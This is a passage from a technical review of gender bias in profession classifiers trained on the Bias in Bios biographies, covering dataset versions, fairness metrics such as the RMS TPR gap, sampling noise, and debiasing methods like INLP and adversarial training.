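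$$\mathrm{Gap}_t = \beta_1 \pi_t + \beta_0$$

At each step, only the people whom the classifier correctly recognised stay in the pool. With $\mathrm{TPR}_t$ as the group's own true positive rate, the other group's rate is $\mathrm{TPR}_t - \mathrm{Gap}_t$, and the new share is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \frac{\pi_t\,\mathrm{TPR}_t}{\pi_t\,\mathrm{TPR}_t + (1-\pi_t)(\mathrm{TPR}_t - \mathrm{Gap}_t)}$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before the gap, but its definition of the gap requires a minus.) The researchers simulated ten steps from several starting shares. Many pairs of rates have the same gap, so they plotted a band of outcomes for each starting share instead of a single line. The imbalances grew over time in these simulations.

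If the two rates for surgeons stayed at 54.5% and 71%, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. In the published simulation, the gap between the rates changes with the share, putting the minority at a greater disadvantage as its share shrinks.

The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a labour market. No new people enter the profession between rounds, anyone the classifier misses is permanently removed, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The simulation is useful as evidence that repeated selection can turn a moderate gap into a large one, but less useful for predicting how quickly this would happen.

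### The dataset as a measuring instrument

Microsoft, which hosts the dataset's code, describes the gender label as binary for simplicity and determined from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label leaves out people who are neither men nor women. They call the label "(likely) self-identified" because they assume most subjects wrote their own biographies or knew the person who did. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) calls it "perceived gender", which is safer when the author is unknown.

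The gender label comes from the pronouns, so an unscrubbed biography contains the words that determined its label. A debiasing method applied to full texts has to remove a very strong signal, much of which is already gone from scrubbed texts. Microsoft's code produces both versions, so results are comparable only between papers that used the same one.

The dataset has no race labels. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, added them by randomly labeling each person white or non-white, with probabilities based on the person's first and last name. They warned that inferring race or gender this way can be inaccurate and reductive, and that people should report these traits themselves. Results on race in these biographies therefore depend on guesses in a way that the gender results do not.

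The professions also differ greatly in size and in their share of women. These are some of the figures from Han and colleagues' training set of 257,478 biographies:

| Profession | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 42,130 | 34,618 | 45.1% |
| Physician | 13,492 | 13,156 | 49.4% |
| Nurse | 1,127 | 11,189 | 90.8% |
| Surgeon | 7,521 | 1,308 | 14.8% |
| Dietitian | 183 | 2,384 | 92.9% |
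| Rapper | 823 | 88 | 9.7% |

The set contains 76,748 professors and 911 rappers, a ratio of 84 to 1. Professors and physicians together make up 40% of it, so they largely determine a classifier's accuracy. The most unequal professions tend to be small, and a true positive rate calculated from a few dozen people, such as the female rappers in a test set, is noisy.

The search pattern also limits the data to people with a biography on the web, and the 28 professions include DJs, poets and yoga teachers but no cleaners, drivers or shop assistants. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the people in the dataset differ from the overall workforce but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. Their view is reasonable for the claim that such gaps exist, but it gives no reason to expect gaps of the same size in other occupations.

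### Slightly different copies

Microsoft's page offers a program that rebuilds the dataset from Common Crawl. Microsoft estimates that this would take about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. Research groups that rebuilt the dataset or got a copy from others ended up with different numbers of biographies.

| Version | Biographies |
|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, original | 397,340 |
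| Peng and colleagues, rebuilt | 397,907 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 393,423 |
| Copy on Hugging Face | 396,189 |

Ravfogel and colleagues explained that 5,557 biographies were no longer on the web. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, gave the same reason for small differences in their data. Missing pages cannot fully explain the differences between versions, because the one that Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) rebuilt for *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* is larger than the original. The copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, is labelled as Ravfogel and colleagues' version, but it has 2,766 more biographies than they reported. Its training set is the same size as Han and colleagues', which suggests that they used the same data.

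The versions differ by little more than 1%, which should hardly affect the results for professors. It could matter more for a group of 88 people, depending on which biographies are missing. Splits can also differ. Akbari and colleagues used one split for fine-tuned BERT and another for frozen representations, to match two earlier papers. A small difference between scores from two papers may therefore come partly from the data, and comparisons are safest when one team runs all the methods on the same copy of the data.

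### Other languages

The original dataset is in English, where a short list of words accounts for most explicit indications of gender. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* added 82,863 biographies in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German, collected in the same way. With a multilingual version of BERT and scrubbed texts, the average absolute difference in accuracy between men and women within a profession was 7.3 points in English, 4.2 in Spanish, 4.9 in German and 8.8 in French. Gaps therefore appear in other languages too, although the lists of professions differ between languages and the gaps are not directly comparable.

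Scrubbing is harder in these languages. A Spanish or French job title often has a masculine and a feminine form, and many adjectives do too, so deleting names and pronouns leaves many explicit gender markers in the text.

The new collections are also less balanced by gender. The English data has about 1.2 men for every woman, compared with 2.5 in French, 2.7 in Spanish and 3.5 in German. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) kept only professions with at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women, which left 16 in English, six in Spanish and four in French. A score based on four professions is much weaker evidence about a method than one based on 28.

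### Is guessing a profession like hiring?

De-Arteaga and colleagues present their study as relevant to online recruiting. Software already uses people's online profiles to advertise jobs and find candidates, so it has to identify their occupations, skills and possible interests. Even the simplest of these tasks, determining someone's current occupation, can be difficult because not every website lists it in a standard form. Recruiters often read candidates' pages to find out, and machine learning could save them the work. Two of the nine authors worked at LinkedIn, which sells recruiting tools.

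This argument works well for a tool that searches the web for surgeons, because the classifier's error is almost the same thing as the harm. If the tool labels a surgeon as a physician, she will not appear in the results, and she loses a chance at a job without knowing it.

The argument is weaker for hiring decisions. An employer wants to know which of several surgeons is best, but the classifier only has to tell surgeons from other people, and the dataset has no information about how good anyone is at their job. The task is also artificially hard because the researchers delete the sentence that states the person's profession, which an employer would be able to read. Finally, the classifier can label any number of people as surgeons, unlike an employer with one vacancy to fill.

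Later papers have often kept the hiring language without changing the task. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) describes the people in the biographies as potential job candidates. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) tells language models that they are an "HR expert" and asks them to choose an occupation from a list. Neither asks the model to make a hiring decision. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a hiring decision, because people ranked candidates by whom they would recommend for a job. Showing equal numbers of men and women corrected the bias for some professions but had no effect for others, where people's preferences persisted.

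Peng and colleagues (2022) added competition to the profession test. They showed crowdworkers eight biographies, four from one profession and four from another that classifiers often confuse with it, such as surgeons and physicians. Each profession had equal numbers of men and women. The participants had to select the four people in the target profession, as a recruiter might choose whom to interview.

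People did poorly, finding 52% to 61% of the right candidates, when picking at random would find 50%. Two trained classifiers found 78% to 89%. These results support the idea that software could help with such a task, but they also suggest that the missing first sentence makes the task unlike anything recruiters normally do.

The experiment also tested whether a classifier's bias carries over to the person using it. On the surgeon task, people working alone found female surgeons less often than male surgeons, but the gap of 6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The classifier with one slot per word had a gap of 16 points. When people saw its recommendations, they found more surgeons overall (74% instead of 61%), but their gap also rose to 16 points. With recommendations from a neural network that had a gap of 7 points, people found 68% of the surgeons and had a gap of 3 points.

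So a TPR gap in a profession classifier can affect whom a person selects, but the size of the effect depends on how people use the recommendations. On the surgeon task, participants followed 81% of the first classifier's wrong recommendations and 65% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may find the simpler classifier's choices easier to understand and so trust them more. The participants were crowd workers rather than recruiters, and they saw the recommendations without any explanation or measure of confidence, so the effect could be quite different in real hiring.

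## Turning predictions into a bias score

Papers that compare debiasing methods usually reduce the TPR gaps of the 28 professions to one number per method. They differ in how they calculate that number, and the choice can change how the same classifiers rank.

### Two classifiers, one table

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 surgeons, 1,000 teachers and 1,000 nurses, and two classifiers, A and B, have the following true positive rates. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the classifier misses women more often than men.

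| Profession | Share of women | A: women | A: men | A: gap | B: women | B: men | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 10% | 60% | 75% | −15 | 65% | 70% | −5 |
| Teacher | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 60% | 80% | −20 |
| Nurse | 90% | 85% | 70% | +15 | 70% | 75% | −5 |

The most common summary is the RMS gap. With $C$ as the number of classes, it is

$$\text{RMS gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\mathrm{Gap}_y^2}$$

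For A this is $\sqrt{(225+0+225)/3}$ and for B it is $\sqrt{(25+400+25)/3}$, both of which equal about 12.2 points. Papers may write this as 0.122. Han and colleagues subtract it from 1 and call the result "fairness", so both classifiers would score 0.878, and higher is better.

The sum of absolute gaps, $\sum_y |\mathrm{Gap}_y|$, is 30 points for both. This sum grows with the number of classes, so it can only be used to compare results on the same set of professions.

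A different kind of score is the correlation between the gaps and the share of women, $\pi_y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_y (\mathrm{Gap}_y - \overline{\mathrm{Gap}})(\pi_y - \bar{\pi})}{\sqrt{\sum_y (\mathrm{Gap}_y - \overline{\mathrm{Gap}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_y (\pi_y - \bar{\pi})^2}}$$

A's correlation is 1. B's is 0, even though B recognises women less often than men in every profession. As Orgad and colleagues explain, the correlation relates a model's behaviour to existing imbalances and does not depend on the size of the gaps. A's correlation would still be 1 if its gaps were 1.5 points instead of 15.

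The worst-class gap is the largest absolute gap for any profession, 15 points for A and 20 for B. A worst-group score is instead the lower of the two genders' results. Averaged over the professions, A's true positive rate is 75% for both women and men, so its worst-group score is 75%. B's rate is 65% for women and 75% for men, so its worst-group score is 65%.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| RMS gap | 12.2 | 12.2 |
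| Sum of absolute gaps | 30 | 30 |
| Correlation with share of women | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-class gap | 15 | 20 |
| Worst-group average TPR | 75% | 65% |

The harm also differs. If A recognised the disadvantaged gender in each profession as often as the other, it would correctly identify 15 more female surgeons and 15 more male nurses. With the same change, B would correctly identify 150 more women: 5 surgeons, 100 teachers and 45 nurses. The RMS gap doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every profession the same weight, however many people the gap affects.

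Something similar happens with real classifiers. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, trained a small network to make BERT's vectors of the biographies independent of gender while keeping information about profession. When the two goals were weighted equally, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was close to zero, but the RMS gap only fell from 16.3 to 12.7 points. Someone who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the bias had almost disappeared.

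### Choices behind a single number

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe such scores as the result of two steps. The first combines the groups within each class and the second combines the classes. Many of the formulas in use for the second step are cases of the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_y |\mathrm{Gap}_y|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the average absolute gap, with $p=2$ it is the RMS gap, and as $p$ grows it approaches the worst-class gap, because a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest gaps. A and B tie at $p=1$ and $p=2$, but B is worse at any higher value. Choosing $p$ is therefore both an ethical and a statistical decision about how much worse one large gap is than several small ones.

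The first step also involves choosing how to measure the difference between groups. Some papers subtract one group's rate from the other's, while others average each group's distance from the mean of the groups. With two groups, the second method gives half the value, so the difference for A's surgeons is 15 points by subtraction and 7.5 by averaging.

Other papers use ratios instead of gaps. A recognises female surgeons 0.8 times as often as male ones. The ratio is arguably the better measure for De-Arteaga and colleagues' concern that classifiers compound existing imbalances, because it, not the gap, determines how much they do so. The common 80% rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8. By this rule, A passes in all three professions, but B fails for teachers, with a ratio of 0.75.

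Deciding which model is fairer is even harder with more than two groups. *Fair Enough* compares two profession classifiers on four groups, defined by gender and whether the person is wealthy. Each classifier does better in some cells of the table, and Han and colleagues say it is "far from clear" which is fairer. They ask researchers to report the make-up of the dataset, the underlying measure (such as TPR), the unit, and the formula and reason for each of the two steps.

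### What the RMS gap leaves out

Squaring removes the sign, so a classifier that misses women in every profession gets the same score as one that misses men equally often. The RMS gap also can't show whether debiasing has overcorrected. If A's surgeon gap went from −15 to +15, the score would stay at 12.2.

It also captures little about false positives. A misses 100 of the 500 female teachers and 100 of the 500 male ones. Suppose it labels the 100 women as nurses and the 100 men as surgeons. The gap for teachers is still zero, but a recruiter searching for surgeons would see 100 male teachers and no female ones. The RMS gap would be the same if A had split both groups evenly between the two wrong labels.

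This problem is smaller on Moji because it has only two classes. Every sad tweet the classifier gets wrong is a false "happy", so the TPR gap for "sad" is the false positive rate gap for "happy" with the sign reversed. An RMS gap of zero on Moji therefore means that equalised odds holds. With 28 professions, a gap of zero does not guarantee equalised odds, because a misclassified surgeon could end up in any of the 27 other classes.

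The score also doesn't show whether a change helped one group or harmed the other. The RMS gap would fall to zero if the lower true positive rate in each of A's professions rose to match the higher one, or if the higher rate fell to match the lower one. The average true positive rate would be 80% in the first case and 70% in the second.

A worst-group score can distinguish these. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, report one for the biographies based on F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of people given a label who belong to that class. For each gender, they average F1 over the professions ("macro-F1"), then take the lower of the two results. Their method is also called KINDER. RLACE and LEACE are earlier methods that remove whatever a linear classifier could use to recover a trait.

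| Vectors | Worst-group macro-F1 | Worst-class gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 70.7 | 47.3 | 16.2 |
| RLACE | 69.1 | 46.8 | 14.8 |
| LEACE | 70.5 | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| KINDER | 73.9 | 41.5 | 15.2 |

LEACE is best by the RMS gap, and KINDER is best by the other two scores. RLACE lowered the RMS gap by 1.4 points, but macro-F1 for the worse-off gender also fell by 1.6. The gap seems to have narrowed partly because the classifier got worse, although F1 and TPR are different measures and the changes are small.

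When there are only two classes, we can also calculate the smaller gap from the worst-class gap and the RMS gap. On Moji, Mogharabin and colleagues report a worst-class gap of 26.3 and an RMS gap of 18.6 after LEACE. The other gap must then be close to zero ($\sqrt{2 \times 18.6^2 - 26.3^2}$ is about 0.5, and less than 3 even allowing for rounding). After KINDER the figures are 16.7 and 14.1, which puts the other gap at about 11. KINDER's worst gap is much smaller, but it leaves a substantial gap in both classes, while LEACE leaves one in only one class. The row for the untreated model must contain a mistake, because a worst-class gap of 25.6 requires an RMS gap of at least 18.1, but the paper gives 17.5.

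### How much of a gap is chance

Even a perfectly fair classifier would not score zero. If it recognises 70% of all rappers regardless of gender, it might by chance recognise 27 of the 34 women in a test set, or only 20. Squaring the gaps between genders or taking their absolute values makes them all positive, so gaps that arise by chance don't cancel out.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this inflates many common measures of disparity between groups, especially when some groups are small. They also showed that the measured variance of a model's performance across groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' scores. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap between their scores, so the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the two sampling variances.

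This lets us estimate a noise floor for the biographies, the RMS gap that a perfectly fair classifier would show through sampling error alone. The estimate below is our own calculation. It multiplies the class counts in Han and colleagues' training set by 25/65, the ratio of test to training data.

If the classifier recognises women and men in profession $y$ with the same probability $p$, and the test set has $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men in that profession, the expected squared gap is

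$$E[\mathrm{Gap}_y^2] = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_w}+\frac{1}{n_m}\right)$$

1. The training set has 88 female and 823 male rappers, which scales to about 34 and 317 in the test set. The term in brackets is then about 0.0327.
2. With $p = 0.7$, multiplying by 0.7 × 0.3 gives 0.0069. The square root is 0.083, so a gap of 8 points for rappers would be unremarkable. For professors, with about 13,300 women and 16,200 men, the same calculation gives only half a point.
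3. The average of the bracketed term over all 28 professions is 0.00702. Multiplied by 0.21, this is 0.00147.
4. The square root is 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

With $p = 0.8$, the floor is 0.034. It can't exceed 0.042, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. It would vary between test sets, typically by about 0.008 in either direction. Six small or very unequal professions (rapper, DJ, yoga teacher, paralegal, interior designer and dietitian) contribute 63% of the squared floor, although they make up only 3% of the biographies.

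The lowest scores in Zhou and colleagues' comparison are not far above this floor. An adversarial method, which trains the representation to defeat classifiers that try to recover gender, had an RMS gap of 6.1 points, and Ravfogel and colleagues' method had 7.9. Subtracting the squared floor from each squared score and taking the square root leaves about 4.7 and 6.9. The correction has little effect on large gaps, lowering the untreated classifier's from 16.3 to 15.8, but it raises the adversarial method's reduction from 63% to 70%. No method could get much below 4 points on this test set except by luck or by becoming less accurate.

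The adversarial method may look fairer partly because it is less accurate. Its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 81.1% without debiasing. A classifier that never predicts "rapper" has a true positive rate of zero for both genders, which removes both the real gap and the noise. If the adversarial method stopped predicting some of the small professions, the correction above is too large, and some of the apparent fairness comes from misclassifying everyone in those professions.

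Zhou and colleagues give a margin of 0.76 points for the adversarial score, based on five runs. If all five runs used the same test biographies, the margin includes variation from training but not from the choice of test biographies. Methods tested on the same biographies share much of the variation from that choice, so the difference between two methods' scores is usually more reliable than either score.

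The floor varies with the score and the dataset. Under the same assumptions, the largest of the 28 gaps would be around 11 points even for a perfectly fair classifier, so a worst-class gap needs more caution than an RMS gap. Moji's test set has 2,000 tweets for each combination of sentiment and dialect, which puts its floor at about 0.014. Sampling error is therefore less likely to explain small differences between methods on Moji.

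Bootstrapping estimates a score's uncertainty by drawing many new test sets from the original one and recalculating the score on each. Lum and colleagues found that this adds the sampling noise a second time, so the resulting ranges often miss the true disparity. They propose a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts both layers of noise. When they applied it to a standard income dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

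### The same model on three test sets

Sampling error depends on the number of people in each group, but some scores also depend on the groups' proportions. Orgad and Belinkov showed this by training a RoBERTa classifier on the original biographies and scoring it on three versions of the test set. One was the original, and the other two had equal numbers of women and men in every profession. They balanced one by repeating biographies of the smaller group (oversampling) and the other by dropping biographies of the larger group (subsampling).

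They used gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision, as well as three statistical criteria. With $Y$ as the true profession, $\hat{Y}$ as the prediction and $A$ as gender, the precision gap for profession $y$ is

$$P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=y, A=1) - P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=y, A=0)$$

The three criteria require certain distributions to be the same for each gender as for everyone:

- Independence: $P(\hat{Y} \mid A) = P(\hat{Y})$. Women and men receive each label equally often, as in demographic parity.
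- Separation: $P(\hat{Y} \mid Y, A) = P(\hat{Y} \mid Y)$. Among people who share a true profession, predictions don't depend on gender, as in equalised odds.
- Sufficiency: $P(Y \mid \hat{Y}, A) = P(Y \mid \hat{Y})$. Among people with the same label, the true professions don't depend on gender, so a label is equally trustworthy for both.

To turn a criterion into a score, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, to measure how far the two distributions differ, and added up the results. A score of zero means that the criterion holds exactly.

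| Score | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| False positive gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| False positive gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
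| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR scores barely change because each true positive rate is calculated for one gender within one profession, so it doesn't depend on how many people of the other gender are present. The small differences come from which biographies the researchers happened to repeat or drop. The sum of 2.35 over 28 professions is an average gap of about 8 percentage points.

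Precision depends on the mix because it compares correct labels with incorrect ones. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses. There are also 9,000 women and 9,000 men in other professions, and the classifier wrongly labels 2% of these women and 0.5% of these men as nurses. The original test set has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and the balanced one has 100 of each.

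| Test set | Women: right and wrong "nurse" labels | Women: precision | Men: right and wrong "nurse" labels | Men: precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 810 and 180 | 82% | 70 and 45 | 61% | +21 |
| Balanced | 90 and 180 | 33% | 70 and 45 | 61% | −28 |

Both rows show the same model, with the same tendency to classify women as nurses. In the original data this is often right because most nurses are women, but in the balanced data it mostly produces errors. The reverse happens in professions with few women. The correlation between the precision gap and the share of women therefore changes from 0.71 to strongly negative.

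The independence score falls almost to zero after balancing because, like demographic parity, it penalises even a perfect classifier when women and men have different professions. On balanced data, a perfect classifier would score zero.

The changes in separation and sufficiency are harder to explain, and Orgad and Belinkov discuss only the precision result. Separation compares people within a profession, so it should be fairly stable. Balancing changes the comparison distribution, because "all nurses" goes from a tenth men to half men, but this effect seems too small to explain a tenfold drop. Sufficiency depends on the gender mix in the same way as precision, but that can't explain why it fell to 0.74 on one balanced set and rose to 9.15 on the other. Subsampling leaves very few people with some combinations of label and gender, and divergences estimated from a few people can be very large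 by chance. The two sets also differ in the relative sizes of the professions.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of debiasing method. In their earlier study, Orgad and colleagues used only subsampled test sets and reported a sufficiency score of 9.45 for an untreated classifier. Scrubbing the training data lowered the score to 4.93. Scoring the same kind of untreated classifier on the original test set gives 1.94.

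Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets so that a measurement of a model's bias does not include bias in the data. This is reasonable for comparing models. But a recruiter would use a classifier on people whose professions are not balanced and would need to know how reliable its labels are for them, so the original mix is the better guide to precision in use. Balancing by subsampling also discards data, which by the calculation above would raise the noise floor of the RMS gap from 0.038 to about 0.049.

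### Why the TPR gap is still the usual score

The TPR gap is stable across these test sets, which is a strong argument for using it. It also works with many classes and is linked to a specific harm. In their example of a program that filters CVs, Orgad and Belinkov consider a gap in false positive rates more forgivable because it doesn't exclude qualified candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the TPR gap because it let them study how a classifier compounds existing imbalances. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey of bias measures for language models, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) already called it the standard metric for Bias in Bios.

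These are good reasons to report the TPR gap, but not to report it alone. Orgad and Belinkov surveyed papers on reducing gender bias. Of the 37 papers listed in their appendix (they give the total as 36 in the text), 13 used no extrinsic measure, 22 used one to three per task, and only two used more. The papers typically didn't explain why they had chosen a particular measure.

Fairness measures do not reliably agree, so a paper that reports only one could make the same method look either effective or nearly useless. Han and colleagues studied only equal opportunity and justified this partly by citing earlier work in which results under different fairness criteria were highly correlated. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, however, oversampling the training data lowered the sufficiency score from 9.45 to 8.32 but raised the sum of false positive gaps from 0.08 to 0.09. Scrubbing nearly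 halved the sufficiency score but reduced the correlation of TPR gaps only from 0.76 to 0.70.

Some recent papers report more than the RMS gap. Mogharabin and colleagues also give the worst-class gap and the worst-group macro-F1, and Akbari and colleagues add a measure of demographic parity. Zhou and colleagues plot each profession's gap against its share of women. However, their method aims to make the representation independent of gender, which is a different goal from equal true positive rates and can conflict with it. All three papers also report accuracy. Some papers combine accuracy and fairness into one number, the distance to an ideal classifier.

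These papers all report the RMS gap, so it remains the easiest way to compare them. Its main weaknesses would matter less if papers also published the true positive rate (TPR) and number of people for each gender in each profession, because readers could then calculate all the TPR-based scores and the noise floor themselves.

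## How each kind of debiasing scores, and what it costs in accuracy

On BERT's vectors of the biographies, the effects of published debiasing methods range from slightly widening the RMS gap to cutting it by 70%. The loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to almost 29 percentage points. The type of method explains only part of this variation. Much of the rest comes from how strongly researchers apply a method and how they choose which version to report. One well-known method cut the gap by 48%, 23% and 8% when three different teams applied it.

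### From chosen directions to learned ones

The oldest debiasing methods treat gender as a direction in vector space and remove it by projection. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to word vectors in 2016. They calculated the direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as profession names, but not from words that are gendered by definition.

Removing the gender direction from only the neutral words can make a profession classifier more biased. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found this in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* when they trained classifiers on the biographies using word vectors treated this way. They explain that the neutral words no longer add noise to the gender signal, so "she" and "her" stand out more. When they removed the direction from the gendered words as well, the bias fell and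 accuracy stayed high.

Directions picked by a person also miss much of the gender information. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by word pairs, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten directions learned from data.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Their method for learning the directions is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero, and INLP moves every text's vector there:

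1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It has one weight for each number in a vector, so its weights form a vector too, $w$.
2. Remove the part of every vector $x$ that lies along $w$. If $w$ has length 1, the new vector is $x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$.
3. Train another classifier on the new vectors. The first direction is now useless, so this classifier has to find a different one.
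4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing, or for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Combine all the removals into one matrix, apply it to every text, and train the profession classifier on the result.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$, and the gender classifier's weights are $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting the score times $w$ gives $x' = x - 2w = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Every other vector also scores 0 after this step, so this classifier can no longer tell women from men.

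The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors more accurately than by always guessing the larger group. A linear profession classifier trained on such vectors can't use gender either, but a nonlinear one may still do so.

Each round removes one dimension if the protected attribute is binary. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a round changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their scores along $w$, so two biographies with the same gender score stay exactly as far apart. But a round also removes any information about profession that lies along $w$. When the researchers used vectors with one slot per word, INLP changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" the most, but the top ten also included "specializes" and "english", which could well help to identify a profession.

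Even if gender is guarded across a whole dataset, it may not be guarded within each profession. A linear classifier might fail to separate women from men overall but still succeed among nurses. Because the TPR gap compares people within a profession, each round of the classification experiments trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. For the tweets, each round trained the dialect classifier on tweets with a single sentiment.

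### The results from 2020

On the tweets, INLP reduced the gap at every level of skew, but the cost in accuracy was high when the skew was strong.

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after | Estimated loss on balanced tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 point |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 3 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 12 points |
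| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8 points |

The last column is an estimate that corrects for the skew in the test tweets, which was probably the same as in training. An 80% skew raises accuracy by roughly 0.3 times the gap, which is 13.5 points before debiasing and 4.5 after, so about half of the 17-point loss would disappear on a balanced test set.

On the biographies, the cost depended on the encoder.

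| Vectors | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per word | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The first row may show no loss of accuracy because 100 directions are a tiny share of a vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so 300 rounds can remove 39% of their dimensions. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.88 to 0.47 for BERT. For summed word vectors it fell to 0.43, compared with the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues reached by scrubbing names and pronouns from the text.

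### Why a rerun found no cost

Two years later, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) ran INLP again on both tasks in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* and found no loss of accuracy. On tweets with 80% skew, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.3% and the gap fell from 0.388 to 0.144. On the biographies, accuracy stayed at 82.3%, but the gap fell by only about a quarter, from 0.149 to 0.114.

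For the tweets, the test set explains part of the difference, because Shen and colleagues used a balanced one. Even allowing for that, accuracy rose by one point in one study and fell by an estimated eight in the other, though both ended with almost the same gap. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the rest, since both teams applied INLP to the hidden layer of a network they had already trained on sentiment.

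The number of directions removed is a likelier explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues called their number of rounds somewhat arbitrary. At 80% skew, they found that the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, and that both fell more sharply afterwards. Shen and colleagues list 300 dialect classifiers for the tweets, but their hidden layer has only 300 numbers. Removing 300 directions would have deleted it entirely, so the version they reported must have lost fewer. They chose between versions using a score that combines accuracy and fairness on balanced development data, which would favour stopping before accuracy collapses.

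For the biographies, both teams tested on the natural mix of professions and genders, so the test set can't explain the difference. The layer probably matters more here. In 2020, INLP was applied directly to BERT's output, which had not been fitted to the task. In the rerun, a network first learned to condense that output into 300 numbers useful for predicting professions. Such a layer may keep profession information in directions that INLP seldom removes. Nobody has tested this by changing one factor at a time, and Shen and colleagues don't give the number of INLP rounds for the biographies.

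A third set of results comes from Mogharabin and colleagues, who compared INLP with their own method, KINDER.

| INLP on BERT biographies | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 | 48% |
| Shen and colleagues | 82.3% | 82.3% | 0.149 | 0.114 | 23% |
| Mogharabin and colleagues | 80.9% | 80.7% | 0.162 | 0.149 | 8% |

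Mogharabin and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well the method did the task on validation data. This favours mild settings, because a method that removes almost nothing barely affects task performance. None of the five earlier projection methods they compared cut the gap on the biographies by more than about a tenth, but this is weak evidence of what those methods could do at stronger settings.

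### Training for fairness

Other methods change how the network learns the task instead of editing vectors afterwards. Shen and colleagues compared several that adjust a small network on top of a frozen encoder.

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess the person's group from the hidden layer. The main network learns to do the task well while making the adversary fail:

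$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding the group. A network can learn to defeat a single adversary without removing much information about the group, so Shen and colleagues used three adversaries at once and trained them to rely on different aspects of the hidden layer.

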